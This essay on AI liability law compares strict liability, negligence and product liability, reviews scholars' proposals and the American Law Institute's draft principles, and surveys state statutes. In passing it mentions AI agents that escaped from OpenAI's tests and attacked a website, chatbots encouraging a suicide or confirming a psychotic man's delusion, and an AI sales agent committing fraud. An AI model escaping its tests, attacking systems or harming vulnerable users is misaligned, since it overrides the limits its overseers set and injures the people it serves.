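Under strict liability, the company is liable however careful it is, so basic protection is its cheapest option because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. If jurors would excuse a company with advanced protection, it would pay $50 million for that protection and owe nothing after a disaster. That is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose with basic protection. So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can give the company a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability here.

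But his figures also show how negligence liability can fail. Comprehensive protection would be best for the public, but if jurors excused only a company that had bought it, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million. A company that cared only about money would go back to basic protection. A regulator could require comprehensive protection before the company released anything. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruin might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

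A company may also escape a suit over a catastrophe because nobody can trace the harm to its model. If criminals attack a power grid with a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to identify them from its logs, but if the model can be downloaded by anyone, the victims may never find out which model was used. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. It also saves little in running costs compared with inspection, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and inspecting them would cost little relative to the possible harm.

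Preventing catastrophic harm, then, has to depend mainly on regulation, but liability still helps. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may avoid paying in full.

### What scholars would have courts require

Scholars disagree about which standard courts should apply. Choi has suggested a professional standard, like the one for doctors. Courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with what competent doctors do, which makes the duty easier to know in advance. But medicine has had a long time to develop shared practices, and AI developers are still arguing about theirs. If courts deferred to custom now, the companies would largely be setting their own standard, which Judge Learned Hand refused to let tug owners do in *The T.J.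 Hooper*.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) favours product law because it focuses on defects in AI products. In a later article, she and Abraham give product law a narrower role and expect that treating every form of AI as a product would usually be unworkable.

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. Product liability law applies only to something that a company has sold or distributed, so it would not cover the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, or a developer whose poor security let someone steal a dangerous model. The ordinary duty of care in negligence can cover both.

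He would change negligence law in two ways. Courts would recognise a duty to prevent some financial and emotional harms, such as fraud by an AI sales agent. They would also adopt a "malfunction" rule for clearly unacceptable behaviour, such as encouraging a suicide or telling a psychotic man that his mother wants to kill him. Jurors could then find the developer negligent without other evidence of carelessness, although the developer could still try to show that it had been careful. The rule would help families who can't find an expert.

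The malfunction rule resembles one from an 1863 English case, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court held that the accident itself was evidence of negligence, since barrels don't normally fall out of windows if people are careful. The inference is weaker for a chatbot that writes billions of replies, because a few terrible ones may get past even very good testing. It is much stronger when similar replies continue for months, as the Raines allege they did.

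Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI. He argues that negligence law can't deal with a danger that no known precaution would prevent, because the plaintiff can't point to a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right about the legal principle, but a judge may hesitate to find a model too harmful for anyone to use when it also helps millions of people.

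They also disagree about causation. Weil thinks plaintiffs will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented an injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 federal case, a woman died of a rare lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug on a doctor's orders. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The disease's rarity made that inference fairly persuasive, but it is less persuasive for suicide, since many people in distress die that way without ever using a chatbot.

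Other writers reject strict liability for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises "across-the-board strict liability", and Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep fault as the general rule. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make companies pay regardless of fault only in some settings, depending on who can reduce and insure the risk that remains. He excludes financial advice because a market crash hurts all customers at once and nobody can insure against it. By the same reasoning, his rule would be poorly suited to an AI catastrophe.

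Several of these writers agree that a developer can be liable without foreseeing exactly how a harm will happen, which would help plaintiffs. Geistfeld thinks the developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because an agent caused an injury in a new or obscure way. OpenAI might not have predicted which website its agents would attack, but it could have foreseen that agents with hacking skills might attack one.

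The most organised attempt at a common standard is the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes the Restatements. For AI, it has produced principles instead of a Restatement because there are too few decided cases to restate. Its council approved the project in October 2024, and Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the main drafters. About 60 advisers, including the chief lawyers of leading AI companies, comment on the drafts.

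The drafters plan to divide duties according to what each company can control. The company that trains a model chooses the data, so it would be responsible for obvious gaps, such as training a medical model only on data from white men. A company that runs a chatbot built on that model can see the conversations, so it would be responsible for monitoring them. This division would give developers a clearer idea of their duties than the Character.AI ruling did, since Judge Conway discussed the defendants as a group when considering their duty of care.

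The principles will leave large gaps, however. They cover only bodily injury and property damage, so a delusional crisis without physical injury may fall outside them. The drafters have also put off deciding when a user is liable for what an AI system does. For agents, *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes distinguishing between cases where the agent drifted from its instructions and cases where the user treated it as a tool or planned the harmful task with it. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, though courts may cite early drafts. Even the finished principles won't be binding until a court or legislature adopts them.

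### Correcting a court's mistakes

If a court gets an ordinary rule of negligence or product law wrong, the legislature can change it. California's legislature narrowed the therapist's duty to protect others in 1985, nine years after Tarasoff. The public would have far less power to change a constitutional ruling, such as a Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment fully protects what chatbots write.

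Another reason settlements are hard to correct is that voters have no part in making them and can't amend them. This is true of Meta's agreement with the states, although a legislature could pass stricter rules. Changes that companies make on their own are the easiest to reverse, but the company decides whether to reverse them.

### Legislatures on the same five questions

A statute can specify exactly what a developer must do, as California's SB 243 does in setting how often covered companies must remind children to take a break. Other statutory duties are about as uncertain as negligence, including Colorado's original duty of reasonable care and California's new ban on disproportionate flattery. A statute can also change before anyone has to obey it, as Colorado's did.

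Legislatures also disagree with each other, for instance over who may sue under their chatbot laws. But unlike a verdict, a statute applies to every company that meets its definition, starting on the same day. Congress could set one rule for the whole country but hasn't.

Legislators' one real advantage on technical questions is that they can consult people who wouldn't normally take part in a lawsuit. Before deciding when a chatbot should refuse to talk, for example, they can hear from clinicians, crisis lines and people whom a chatbot has helped. But they don't have better figures than a court would, and they may not have the staff to enforce a complicated rule. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* doubts that state governments have enough expertise to oversee AI laws. California's SB 813 would have relied on outside standards and shielded developers that complied with them.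 Outside standards could bring in more expertise, but their independence would depend on who wrote them.

Legislators can correct their mistakes more easily than courts can. Colorado's legislature passed a replacement for the state's AI Act in nine days, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But legislators can also be persuaded to weaken a good rule, and technology companies have more lobbyists than the parents of injured children do.

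Statutes have the clearest advantage on the gravest risks because they can apply before anyone is hurt, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Ramakrishnan thinks independent experts or officials need the power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 he thought they were appearing.

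Geistfeld also suggests ways for legislatures to make liability work better. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for and disclose such incidents, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Published safety plans would make this rule easier to apply because they would show what other developers were doing. Geistfeld hopes that building these disclosures into liability rules will create a "race to the top".

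Developers might describe their precautions as vaguely as possible so that nobody could hold them or their competitors to the details. A legislature could prevent that by requiring the plans to include specific tests and results, but that would make a First Amendment challenge like xAI's more likely.
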